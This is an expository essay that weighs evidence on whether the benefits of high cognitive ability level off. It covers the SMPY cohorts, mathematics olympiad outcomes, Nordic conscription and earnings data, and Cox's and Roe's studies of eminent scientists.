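Acceleration could explain part of the gap between the top and bottom quarters if the top quarter received more of it, which it probably did, since higher scorers could take on more. Suppose, generously, that acceleration doubles a child's chance of a patent, and that 95 per cent of the top quarter had it but only 20 per cent of the bottom quarter. Acceleration alone would then produce a 1.6-fold gap. In the threefold example, that would leave a 1.8-fold gap for ability to explain and lower the factor from 4.5 per SD to about 2.3. With the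 same shares, acceleration would have to multiply a child's chances by almost seven to explain the whole threefold gap.

Comparing people with equal degrees partly answers Hoel. Lubinski and Benbow report that the pattern across the quarters also holds after controlling for the standing of the university people attended. This control should have removed the top quarter's lead if it came only from getting into better universities. Such comparisons may even understate the effect of ability, because lower scorers with doctorates from top universities are probably more driven than higher scorers with the same degrees. But a child who took calculus at 13 keeps that head start whatever degree follows, so controlling for degrees doesn't remove it.

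It is also unclear how much of the acceleration to subtract, because part of what ability does is let children benefit from faster teaching. The acceleration belongs in the estimate if the aim is to predict what a more able person will achieve in a world that gives such people better opportunities, but not if the aim is to learn how much more an able person does with the same opportunities.

Women's doctorates show how much opportunity can change an outcome when ability stays roughly the same. Lubinski and colleagues compare three American studies of people in the top 1 per cent. In Terman's study, which began in the 1920s, 27 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women earned doctorates. In a study that began in 1960, the figures were 30 and 5 per cent. In SMPY's first two cohorts, from the 1970s, they were 28 and 24 per cent. The women's rate rose about sixfold in half a century, while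 the men's hardly moved. One SD of ability would not produce a change that large under any of the plausible slopes above.

### How much the scores explain

Another common objection is that test scores account for very little of the variation in achievement. Lubinski and Benbow give an example, but it concerns the kind of creative work people did, not whether higher scorers produced more of it. Of 563 study members who took extra tests of spatial ability as teenagers, 160 had published a refereed paper or secured a patent by age 48. The researchers tried to predict which of four categories (patents and three groups of academic fields) each of the 160 belonged in. SAT scores from age 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18 per cent.

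Even so, one should expect a small share of variance for the amount of work too. If 5 per cent of the bottom quarter and 15 per cent of the top quarter hold a patent, the top quarter's rate is three times as high. But which quarter someone belongs to accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in who has a patent, because most people in both quarters don't have one.

The low share does matter to anyone who wants to pick out future scientists at 13. Things other than ability clearly count for a lot. Men in the third cohort worked 48 hours a week on average, with an SD of 11 hours. At 50, the leaders in science and technology from the fifth cohort had put more time into their careers and had narrower interests than their peers. If hours or interests correlate with test scores, some of their effect shows up in the quartile comparison as an effect of ability.

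### What a patent measures

SMPY's researchers like patents as a measure because they are easy to count and hard to fake. But whether someone has one depends heavily on their job. By age 33, men and women in the third cohort had earned doctorates at almost the same rate, yet 17.8 per cent of the men and 4.3 per cent of the women held patents. Among those who had qualified on the mathematics test, men were still twice as likely as women to hold one. In the fifth cohort, 26.6 per cent of the former graduate students, whose field practically guaranteed contact with patentable work, held patents, compared with 14.5 per cent of the whole third cohort. So part of the top quarter's lead in patents in the quartile comparison may reflect a preference for engineering over law.

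Patent and paper counts are poor guides to discovery. One person in the Duke group held 43 patents, but an important idea may produce one patent or none, and general relativity would count as only a few papers.

A subtler problem is that a yes-or-no outcome exaggerates differences in output, and does so more strongly the rarer it is. In the earlier imaginary population, where ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 along a straight line, someone at 2.4 SDs in ability and someone at 3.1 differ in expected achievement by only about a third of an SD. Their chances of reaching a level of achievement that 1 per cent of the population reaches are about 9 and 19 per cent, a twofold difference. For a level that only 1 person in 10,000 reaches, the difference is about 3.5-fold.

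Being 4.5 times as likely to hold a patent therefore does not mean producing 4.5 times as much. Output could rise steeply with ability, or by the same modest amount with each step up in ability. To find out which, we would need to know how much each person produced and how good it was, but SMPY mostly counted people who had done something at least once.

Like Terman's study, this one has too few people at the very top. One SMPY member, Terence Tao, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006 at the age of 31. Lubinski and Benbow mention him and add that a mathematics test would have identified the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman's mostly verbal test rejected. But one medallist among 5,000 people can't show whether someone in the top 1 in 100,000 is more likely to win a medal than someone in the top 1 in 10,000. Showing that requires either the records of an entire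 country or a contest much harder than the SAT.

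## Conscription tests, mathematics olympiads and patent records

SMPY's researchers helped the children they were studying, so it is hard to tell how much of the top scorers' lead came from ability. Armies, school districts and competition organisers also test large numbers of young people, but most give high scorers little help afterwards. Economists and sociologists have linked several of these sets of scores to later records of papers, patents and pay. Nearly all the studies find that achievement keeps rising with ability. The prominent exception, a Swedish study, addresses a slightly different question.

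### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20 who have not started university. Each country sends up to six contestants, normally chosen through national competitions, and they attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in databases of mathematics doctorates, papers and citations. Their average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

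The third column below gives their estimates of how much each outcome rises per extra point, comparing contestants from the same country and adjusting for the year. The last column scales these estimates to an 11-point difference.

| Outcome | All contestants | Per extra point | Per 11 points (1 SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
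| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of honour | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.33 percentage points |
| Mathematics papers | about 3 each | +2.6% | +33% |
| Citations | about 34 each | +4.3% | +59% |

Nearly all of these contestants were among the best young mathematicians in their countries, yet higher scores were still associated with more achievement on every measure. Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. This is hard to reconcile with returns to ability levelling off near this point. The Fields Medal row is based on only about nine winners, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

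An SD of olympiad scores is also a much smaller step than an SD of ability in the whole population. If the contestants were a random sample of everyone above 1 in 100,000 in mathematical ability, an SD among them would be only about a fifth of a population SD. A 33 per cent rise in papers per contestant SD would then mean roughly a fourfold rise per population SD. But some countries send much weaker teams than others, which widens the spread. If an SD among contestants were half a population SD, the factor would be about 1.8. The olympiad data are therefore good evidence that the slope is positive far into the tail, but they leave its steepness very uncertain.

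Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who went on to a mathematics doctorate with everyone else who earned one between 1990 and 2010, about 89,000 people. The medallists published more and were cited more, even compared with graduates of the ten top-ranked mathematics schools. The gap was much larger for the highest honours, with gold medallists fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as doctoral graduates of those ten schools. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter more for exceptional research than for routine work. That may be right, but rare outcomes exaggerate differences in output, as they did with SMPY's patents, so the fiftyfold gap alone does not show that returns steepen.

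Olympiad scores are an imperfect measure of ability because they reflect practice as well as talent, and Agarwal and Gaule say they are agnostic about the mixture. In their appendix, they also raise the possibility that a high score itself helps, by boosting a student's confidence or easing entry to a better university. If so, some of the slope comes from doing well in the contest rather than from ability. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang still argue in *Finding Young Einsteins* that science olympiads in general, which produce only about 1,000 medallists a year, are a powerful early signal of scientific talent.

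### The same score in a poorer country

Olympiad contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than those from high-income countries. Yet compared with contestants from high-income countries who had the same score, they were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations.

The 34 per cent shortfall in papers is equivalent to about 13 olympiad points, at 2.6 per cent a point. The shortfall in citations is also equivalent to about 13 points, and the shortfall in doctorates to 16. So coming from a low-income country reduced these outcomes by as much as scoring more than a full SD lower at the olympiad.

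Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why people from poorer countries publish less than people from rich countries with the same olympiad score. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and a talented student there may need to choose a better-paid career. Students there may also train harder for the olympiad because a medal helps them get into a university, in which case equal scores would overstate their ability. Medallists from poorer countries do not seem more likely than those from rich countries to have gone into other academic fields, or into industry jobs that leave a trace online. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if everyone had published at the rich-country rate, the whole group would have produced about 10 per cent more papers and 17 per cent more citations. Estimates of the returns to ability therefore depend on the surroundings of the people studied.

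### Inventors in Finland and the United States

Finland conscripts its young men and tests their ability in the first weeks of service. The test has a section of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, and others on verbal and arithmetic skills. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used these scores to study who becomes an inventor, meaning someone named on a patent. The same team's 2018 paper, *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, describes the data, which include test scores for men who served from 1982 onwards and patents up to 2012.

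The share of inventors keeps rising up to the highest score. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) cites a later paper by the team, which found that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the visual puzzles are inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. If scores follow a bell curve and between 1 and 5 per cent of men get the highest score, the two groups are about 3 SDs apart. A sevenfold rise over 3 SDs means that the rate multiplies by about 1.8 to 2 per SD. This is a minimum, since the lower rate is less than 1 per cent. It is close to the factor of about 2 from the wider comparisons in SMPY, although the Finnish army, unlike SMPY, did not arrange for its best scorers to skip grades.

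Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the original paper's finding that IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation that the model captures, and parents' education for 16 per cent. Most men with the highest score never patent anything, so the model leaves most of the variation unexplained, and IQ accounts for two-thirds of a small amount. Agarwal and Gaule describe the same team's correlation between IQ and invention as relatively weak. As with SMPY's patents, a weak correlation is compatible with a sevenfold difference in rates.

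The figure is more useful for comparing occupations. Parents' education is the main factor among doctors and lawyers, accounting for 40 and 53 per cent of the explained variation respectively, while IQ accounts for much less.

American data show a larger role for the family. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records for 1.2 million inventors to tax records. According to Agarwal and Gaule's summary of the study, children from the richest 1 per cent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families below the median income, and children born in Massachusetts are five times as likely as those born in Alabama.

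Bell and colleagues used test scores from New York City's public schools, which had given standardised tests to children in grades three to eight since 1989, to see how much of the gap in patenting between rich and poor came from ability. Third-grade mathematics scores, from about age eight, predicted who later got a patent. But *The Lifecycle of Inventors*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports that these scores accounted for only about 30 per cent of the gap. According to PBS, among children who scored well, those from low-income families were significantly less likely to become inventors than richer children.

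Test scores explained more of the gap between rich and poor children as the children got older. Working backwards, Bell and colleagues estimated that differences in ability at birth would explain only 5.7 per cent of it. This small figure is compatible with a steep slope, because ability can matter a great deal within each group even if the two groups differ little in ability. But the result does mean that a test score at 12 or 18 already reflects some of the effect of a child's surroundings, which the studies of conscripts can't remove.

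### Ordinary outcomes in four cohorts

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) looked beyond unusual achievements such as patents and Fields Medals. It examined whether ability stops helping with more ordinary parts of life, as people sometimes claim it does above an IQ of 100 or 120. It used four long-running studies, the earliest begun in 1957, with representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom totalling 48,558 people. Each study measured ability in youth and later recorded education, occupation, health and social life.

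Most outcomes improved with ability, and those that did not were mostly unrelated to it. A straight line described the relationships well. Allowing for a curve explained on average only an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation, and most of the larger curves did not reappear in another cohort or a later survey. Brown, Wai and Chabris found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping, and no harm from high ability.

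The 0.1 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a complete plateau would add little to the variation explained. Suppose that achievement stopped rising at IQ 120 in the imaginary population used earlier, where ability and achievement correlate at 0.5. Allowing for the bend would explain only about 0.6 per cent more of the variation than a straight line, because only one person in eleven is above 120. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 0.2 per cent. It is better evidence against a threshold that the bends did not recur, since a real threshold should appear in one cohort after another.

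The sample also has few people with very high IQs. On a bell curve, about 4,400 of the 48,558 people would have an IQ above 120, but only about 66 would be above 145, and one or two above 160. The study is strong evidence against a threshold at 120 but provides almost no evidence about what happens beyond 145, where the olympiad contestants and SMPY's third cohort are more informative.

### Sweden's highest earners

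*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Sweden also tested its conscripts, at 18 or 19, on verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic. The paper matches the scores of 59,387 men to their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. The Swedish wage registers cover everyone, including the very rich, whom surveys usually miss.

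Better-paid men had higher scores over most of the range, up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one SD above the mean, or an IQ of 115, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The top 1 per cent earned twice as much as the next 2 or 3 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Job prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' view that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

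The plateau is too large to be explained by sampling error. The top 1 per cent includes about 590 men, enough to estimate their average ability to within about 0.08 SD, and the plateau covers roughly the whole top tenth of earners. The slight dip at the very top is less certain.

The scores are coarse. The army graded men from 1 to 9, and on the standard definition of that scale the top grade begins 1.75 SDs above the mean, at an IQ of about 126, so men with IQs of 130 and 160 would get the same grade. This limits what the Swedish data can show about exceptional ability, but it probably did not create the plateau. Finland uses a similar nine-point scale, and the shape of the Finnish curve hardly changed when Terviö replaced that scale with a much finer score.

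### Ability at a given income, income at a given ability

Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by pay and calculated the average ability at each level of pay. Measuring the returns to ability requires the reverse, which is the average pay at each level of ability. One curve can be flat where the other is rising.

In the simplest case, where ability and pay both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, men 2 SDs above average in pay would average 1 SD above in ability, and the reverse would also hold. Average ability would rise in a straight line with pay, and average pay would rise in a straight line with ability. The Swedish plateau departs from that pattern, so it does provide some evidence about how people come to earn very high wages.

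Suppose a country has 10,000 men with an IQ of 100, 1,000 with an IQ of 120 and 100 with an IQ of 140. Ordinary jobs pay €30,000 and successful careers pay €60,000. The chance of a successful career is 5 per cent at an IQ of 100, 30 per cent at 120 and 60 per cent at 140. One in ten of the successful men, whatever his IQ, then gets a lucky break that doubles his pay.

| | Men | Earning €30,000 | Earning €60,000 | Earning €120,000 | Average pay |
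|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 450 | 50 | €31,800 |
| IQ 120 | 1,000 | 700 | 270 | 30 | €40,800 |
| IQ 140 | 100 | 40 | 54 | 6 | €51,600 |
| Average IQ | | 101.5 | 109.8 | 109.8 | |

Average pay rises with every step in ability, and men with an IQ of 140 are twelve times as likely to earn €120,000 as men with an IQ of 100. But men earning €120,000 have the same average IQ as men earning €60,000, because the difference in their pay is due only to luck. Most of the top earners have an IQ of 100 because there are so many more men with that IQ.

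A small change makes the curve turn down. If twenty more men with an IQ of 100 move from ordinary jobs to ones paying €120,000 because their families own the firm, the average IQ of the top earners falls to 107.9, below that of the men earning half as much. Average pay still rises with ability, from about €32,000 to €51,600.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu worked out the general version of this in a 2012 paper on why top performers are often not the most able. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In one, simulated people of varying skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. In the other, chance adds to or subtracts from each person's performance. When early success feeds on itself strongly enough, or chance matters enough, the people with the most extreme results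 are less skilled on average than those with moderately good ones. Very skilled people are rare, and they already succeed so often that luck can't improve their results much, while there are enough moderately skilled people that some will be very lucky. Denrell and Liu concluded that whether the top performers are the most skilled depends on whether skill alone can produce an extreme result or luck is also needed.

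The Swedish result may still reflect a plateau among men who have already succeeded. In the example, ability has no effect on the last step from €60,000 to €120,000, and the same may be true of Swedish wages. If so, more ability would not move a man further up the pay scale once he had reached a certain level of success. Men with an IQ of 140 could still earn more on average than men with an IQ of 120.

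### Finland and Norway have no plateau

Terviö repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish data that were as similar as he could make them. He used conscription scores and earnings between ages 35 and 45, and the strictest version of his sample had 336,000 men. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost identical for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Above that they diverge, because average ability in Finland rises faster and faster with earnings. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were, on average, 8 percentiles higher in ability than those at the 80th, and men in the top 1 per cent were 12 percentiles higher than those at the 90th. The share of men with the highest of the nine grades reached 29 per cent in the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, while in Sweden it fell steeply among the highest-paid.

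He also plotted the reverse, average earnings at each level of ability. The curve rises throughout, almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and then a little more steeply. The Finnish statistics office had replaced each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median for that group, which would tend to flatten the curve near the top, so the true slope there may be steeper.

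*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports nearly the same pattern in both countries. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one SD higher than median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores.

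Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that Swedish and Finnish records may separate earnings from capital income differently, which would matter most for business owners at the top, or that the Swedes who later became rich may have put less effort into the army's test. He considers a real difference between the two economies possible but can't think of a mechanism for it. The samples also differ. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the Swedish paper as saying that 670,203 men entered full-time work in the period, but only 59,387 met the requirements of a compulsory test and eleven years of recorded wages. If these requirements excluded men with irregular careers unevenly at the top, they might have changed the shape of the curve there, but this is a guess.

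Even in Finland and Norway, the best-paid 1 per cent are far from being the most able 1 per cent. In Sweden, the best-paid 1 per cent average about one SD above the median earner in ability, but they would average about 2.7 SDs above if pay followed ability perfectly. High pay is a loose guide to ability in all three countries, so the sums that AI companies offer some researchers are unlikely to reflect their ability closely.

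### Papers, patents and pay

Papers, citations and patents keep rising with ability as far as anyone has measured. Pay does too in Finland, where Terviö plotted it against ability directly. The claim that pay levels off comes only from Sweden, where the curve shows average ability at each level of pay. Some of the apparent contrast between pay and patents therefore comes from how the data were plotted. Average test scores might also level off among the people with the most patents, because luck and early success affect inventors too.

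Still, pay is likely to follow ability less closely than patents do. Family background helps people enter well-paid professions, which fits the Finnish finding that parents' education counted for more than IQ in becoming a doctor or lawyer, but for less than IQ in becoming an inventor. Keuschnigg and colleagues argue that pay also builds on itself, because a lucky early promotion puts someone in line for the next one. Able people may also choose work that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. A mathematician who turns down a job in finance lowers the average pay of people with very high scores and raises their average number of papers.

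## Estimating the intelligence of eminent scientists

Armies and olympiads tested young people before anyone knew what they would achieve, but some psychologists have tried to estimate the intelligence of people already famous for their achievements. Many of these people died before intelligence tests existed, so the psychologists used historiometry, the statistical study of historical figures from biographical records.

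In 1917, before he began his study of gifted children, Terman estimated the childhood IQ of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton from a biography. He concluded that it was not far from 200, according to Leta Hollingworth's *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (1942). On the old mental-age formula, that meant Galton at four was doing things that most children manage at eight. Terman's student Catharine Cox then applied the method to 301 people.

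### From biography to IQ

Cox (1926), in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, began with a list of the 1,000 most eminent people in history, which the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had compiled by measuring how much space biographical dictionaries gave each person. *Shifting the Spotlight* (Huenestein, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on the eight women in Cox's sample, describes how Cox selected and rated people from this list. She kept those whose eminence was beyond question, who owed it to achievement rather than chance, and who had left adequate records. Cox, Terman and the psychologist Maud Merrill then independently looked for signs of early development and estimated two IQs for each person on the Stanford-Binet scale, one for ages up to 16 and one for ages 17 to 26.

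The raters sometimes had little evidence to work from. Benjamin Franklin had two years of school, taught himself the rest, and as a boy invented pallets that helped him swim faster. According to *What Was Benjamin Franklin's IQ*, an article from RIOT IQ, a company that sells an IQ test, the raters estimated his IQ at 145 from this evidence.

Less was recorded about the children of blacksmiths than about the children of nobles. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son who had little schooling and discovered electromagnetic induction, received IQ estimates of 105 for childhood and 150 for early adulthood. His rank among people his age is unlikely to have risen that far, so most of the increase must reflect how much biographers knew about each period of his life. Raters who know nothing remarkable about a child have little reason to estimate an IQ much above 100.

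Cox recognised this and concluded that the group's true IQs were substantially higher than the estimates. Her correction raised the statesmen's average from 135 to 155 for childhood and from 142 to 165 for early adulthood, multiplying each average's distance from 100 by about 1.55. She warned that the corrected figures were not exact values for any person or even any group. People who compile lists of "the IQs of geniuses" often ignore this warning. For example, RIOT IQ traces the claim that Franklin had an IQ of 160 to a correction for American statesmen as a group.

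The correction assumes that the missing records would have shown more brilliance. That is plausible for people who went on to do brilliant things, but it makes the argument partly circular, because their later eminence becomes a reason to raise the estimates of their childhood IQs.

Cox also rated the geniuses' characters, and for these ratings she measured how well two raters agreed. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.83 and averaged 0.53. The raters probably agreed more on IQ, since the age at which a child learned Latin is easier to establish than how persistent the child was. But raters who read the same biography share its mistakes, so even perfect agreement would not show that an estimate was right.

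### Estimated IQ and eminence

Cox found a correlation of 0.25 between estimated IQ and rank on Cattell's list. More famous people attract more biographers, who find more evidence of childhood achievement, and this alone would raise their estimated IQs. When Cox held the quality of the records constant, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Rank on this list also partly reflects fame. Cattell measured column inches, and a general who won a well-known battle can get more of them than a mathematician whose theorem few readers understand. The less closely fame tracks achievement, the weaker any correlation between IQ and rank will be.

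More than 80 years later, Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, re-analysed 282 of the cases with unpublished health data from a second study by Cox. Eminence still rose with IQ after they allowed for the quality of the records and differences between ten fields. Estimated IQ was higher for people with better mental health in early life, but also for people with worse physical health. The blog Dienekes (2009) quotes their comparison of fields, in which philosophers and imaginative writers had above-average IQs and commanders, composers and artists had below-average ones.

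The differences in estimated intelligence between fields may reflect the method more than the people. Raters can compare a precocious writer's letters and poems with the work of ordinary children, but composing a minuet at five earns no credit on the Stanford-Binet scale.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton concluded in 2016 that the relation between IQ and genius is small and depends heavily on the field and on traits such as persistence and openness to experience. But we should expect a small correlation in a group this select. In the imaginary population used earlier, the correlation among people who reach a one-in-a-million level of achievement would be only about 0.11. Cox's correlation of 0.16 is therefore not a sign of a plateau, but it isn't good evidence against one either, because nobody can be sure that the adjustment removed all the effect of richer records.

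### Anne Roe's 64 scientists

Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe avoided the problem of missing records by testing living people. She chose 64 eminent American scientists, most of them in their forties and fifties, using the membership lists of scholarly organisations and the opinions of experts in each field. Her selection method comes closer to measuring achievement than Cattell's column inches did, although reputation among colleagues is still a kind of fame. *Roe's scientists* (Hsu, 2016) lists the 64 scientists. Eleven of them, including the physicist Julian Schwinger and the chemist Linus Pauling, won Nobel prizes, some long after Roe tested them.

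Ordinary IQ tests would have been too easy for the scientists, so Roe made three short tests from difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical problems supplied by the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT. The table gives the median number of correct answers in each field.

| Field | People | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 20 | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Experimental physicists | 10 | 46.6 | 11.7 | – |
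| Theoretical physicists | 12 | 64.2 | 13.8 | – |
| Psychologists | 14 | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Anthropologists | 8 | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

The physicists have no mathematical score because the few Roe tested solved nearly every problem. Theoretical physicists did best on the verbal and spatial tests. Experimental physicists had the lowest verbal median, and anthropologists solved little more than half as many mathematical problems as biologists. Spatial scores fell with age, so the older scientists would probably have done better on that test when they were younger.

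Terman's mostly verbal test had excluded one of the experimental physicists, Luis Alvarez, when he was a boy. His field had the lowest verbal scores on Roe's list.

### What the IQ conversion can bear

To express the results as IQs, Roe gave her test problems to doctoral students at Teachers College, Columbia University's education school, who also took standard IQ tests. She used their results to build a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

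| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

The highest of these figures, which people often quote as the IQs of great scientists, can't be accurate measures of rarity. An IQ of 194 should occur in about one person in five billion, roughly twice the world's population in 1950. Yet two geneticists and a psychologist got that score on the mathematical test by solving 27 of 30 problems. Above the median, each additional problem added roughly three or four IQ points. Presumably few of the education students scored close to the best scientists, in which case the top of Roe's scale is extrapolated from much lower scores.

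The median verbal score is also doubtful. If IQ follows a bell curve, only about 800 Americans of any age would have had a verbal IQ of 166 or more in 1950. The median implies that 32 of them were among Roe's 64 scientists, which is hard to believe when they could also have gone into law, literature or journalism.

The conversion matters because the argument against a threshold depends on how far eminent scientists outscore ordinary ones. Hsu argues that Roe's scientists scored much higher than scientists in general, which should not happen if ability stopped mattering once someone was able enough to become a scientist. The logic is sound, and the size of the gap can also be used to estimate how steeply the chance of eminence rises with IQ. Suppose scientists' IQs follow a bell curve with an average of 130 and an SD of 10. If the chance of eminence doubled with every 15 points, roughly the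 slope found in the wider comparisons of patents, eminent scientists would average about 5 points more than other scientists.

Roe's medians give very different slopes. The spatial median, 7 points above 130, implies that the chance of eminence roughly triples with every 15 points. The mathematical median implies an increase by a factor of about 37, and the verbal median by a factor of more than 200. Some of the difference may be real, but much of it must come from the conversion.

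The raw scores are more trustworthy because comparing them doesn't require an IQ scale. Eminent scientists solved far more hard problems than doctoral students did, but the students were studying education, and the scientists had two or three more decades of reading, which helps on a verbal test. Ordinary physicists and biologists of the same age would have been a better comparison group.

At the low end, two experimental physicists scored in the 120s on the verbal test, and other eminent scientists scored in the same range on the spatial test. Probably nobody scored that low on all three tests, but evidently a scientist could reach the top of a field without being exceptional in all three abilities.

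### IQ and citations among people with doctorates

Sociologists compared ordinary scientists' IQs with how often their work was cited, which Roe did not do. In 1966 Alan Bayer and John Folger took a group of biochemists who had earned doctorates in the late 1950s and compared their IQ scores from school with how often other scientists had cited them. The correlation was very close to zero. *Social Stratification in Science*, a 1973 book by Jonathan and Stephen Cole, also found almost no relation between scientists' IQs and how often others cited their work.

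In a later meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues estimated the correlation between research productivity and scores on the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admission. After correcting for range restriction, it was 0.09 for the verbal part, 0.11 for the quantitative part, and 0.21 for the tests of knowledge in a particular subject.

The apparent plateau in these results, which starts at or below the level of a doctorate, may be an effect of selection. A doctorate takes drive as well as ability, and selecting on both hides the effect of each. In a simple model, ability and drive are unrelated in the population, each correlates at 0.5 with achievement, and the remaining variation is luck. If the 1 per cent of people with the highest sum of ability and drive earn doctorates, their average IQ is 128 and the correlation between ability and achievement among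 them is only 0.09, although ability still helps everyone as much as before. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss a correlation that small.

If ability stopped helping above the bar, the same assumptions would produce a correlation of about −0.38, because the cleverest people with doctorates would tend to be the least driven. A result near zero would therefore be evidence against a plateau. But this depends on what determines who earns a doctorate. If a third factor unrelated to achievement, such as family money, mattered as much as ability and drive, the correlations would be about 0.28 without a plateau and −0.22 with one. A result near zero would then not distinguish between the two possibilities.

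The studies show that IQ barely predicts which people with doctorates will be cited most, but that doesn't settle whether a scientist with the same drive and more ability would do better.

### Feynman's 124

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects much of this literature. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, he writes that there is no good evidence that Einstein or the physicist Richard Feynman had extremely high IQs, and that the difference between a high IQ and a super-high one does not seem to have any real-world consequences. He counts Roe's work among several famous older studies that he considers full of problems, but he examines only SMPY in detail there.

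Einstein almost certainly never took an intelligence test. RIOT IQ (2025) points out that the first successful one appeared in 1905, when he was already an adult, and was for children. The IQ of 160 that newspapers repeat is an estimate they attribute to unnamed academics.

Feynman took an IQ test at school and reportedly scored 124. Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) cites a supposed 1 in 505 million chance of a test being wrong by 30 points, and concludes that something is wrong with either that figure or IQ. The post mentions the suggestion that the test favoured verbal over mathematical ability, but notes that Feynman's autobiography sold 500,000 copies, though a ghostwriter helped him write it.

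The figure of 1 in 505 million accounts only for the small change in score when someone soon retakes the test. Scores change much more between childhood and adulthood. With the correlation of 0.75 assumed earlier for Terman's candidates, people with an adult IQ of 160 would have averaged 145 as children, and about one in sixty would have scored 124 or less. A low ceiling on the test would make such a score more likely. If the school's test went no higher than about 135, a boy with full marks in mathematics and 115 on the verbal part would average 125. Feynman's top-five finish in the 1939 Putnam competition, a very hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, suggests that he would have hit the ceiling in mathematics.

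The score could be accurate even if achievement keeps rising with IQ, though. In the imaginary population, which has no plateau, people at a one-in-a-million level of achievement have an average IQ of about 136. About one in five of them has an IQ of 124 or below, and only 3 per cent are above 160. Yet a person with an IQ of 145 is about twelve times as likely to reach that level as someone with an IQ of 130.

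Hoel can therefore be right that famous physicists often lacked extreme IQs and still be wrong that extreme IQs make no difference. His argument has the same flaw as using the average ability of Sweden's top earners to infer that the returns to ability plateau.

A reader of an earlier essay in The Intrinsic Perspective also argued that Hoel confuses a test score with the ability the test is meant to measure. Some people are four SDs above average in ability, the reader wrote, but they are probably not the same people who score 160. Such measurement error is a good reason to distrust Feynman's 124, Franklin's 145 and Einstein's 160. It matters much less for averages over thousands of people, such as the olympiad contestants or the Finnish conscripts, because errors in both directions largely cancel, and the remaining error usually makes the slope look flatter than it is.

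### The able people who left no record

Hollingworth reports that Terman pointed out the main weakness of starting with eminent people, which is that such studies include only those who realised their potential. Others just as able may have died young, or lacked opportunities because they were girls, younger sons or children of the poor. A list of geniuses with high IQs therefore can't show how many equally intelligent people achieved nothing notable.

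If there were 500 eminent American scientists in 1950, all with IQs above 145, about 130,000 other American adults would also have had IQs that high. Fewer than one in 250 people above 145 would then have been eminent scientists. In principle, the bell curve can be used to estimate how many people at each IQ level were not eminent, as it was for ordinary scientists in the comparison with Roe's medians. Comparing how common each level is among eminent scientists and in the population would then show how much more likely eminence becomes from one level to the next.

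But this works only if the scores of eminent people are on the same scale as everyone else's, and neither Cox's corrected estimates nor Roe's converted ones are. Poverty and discrimination would also distort the comparison unless they held back the same share of people at every level of ability. In practice, children from rich families got more schooling, which raised their test scores and also helped them become eminent, so part of the apparent return to intelligence would be a return to being born into a rich family.

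## Why a few scientists produce so much

Scientists differ far more in how much they publish than athletes do in how fast they run. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics in 9.81 seconds, and the runner-up, Justin Gatlin, was less than 1 per cent slower. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, draws this contrast and notes that fewer than 1 per cent of 15 million scientists published at least one paper every year.

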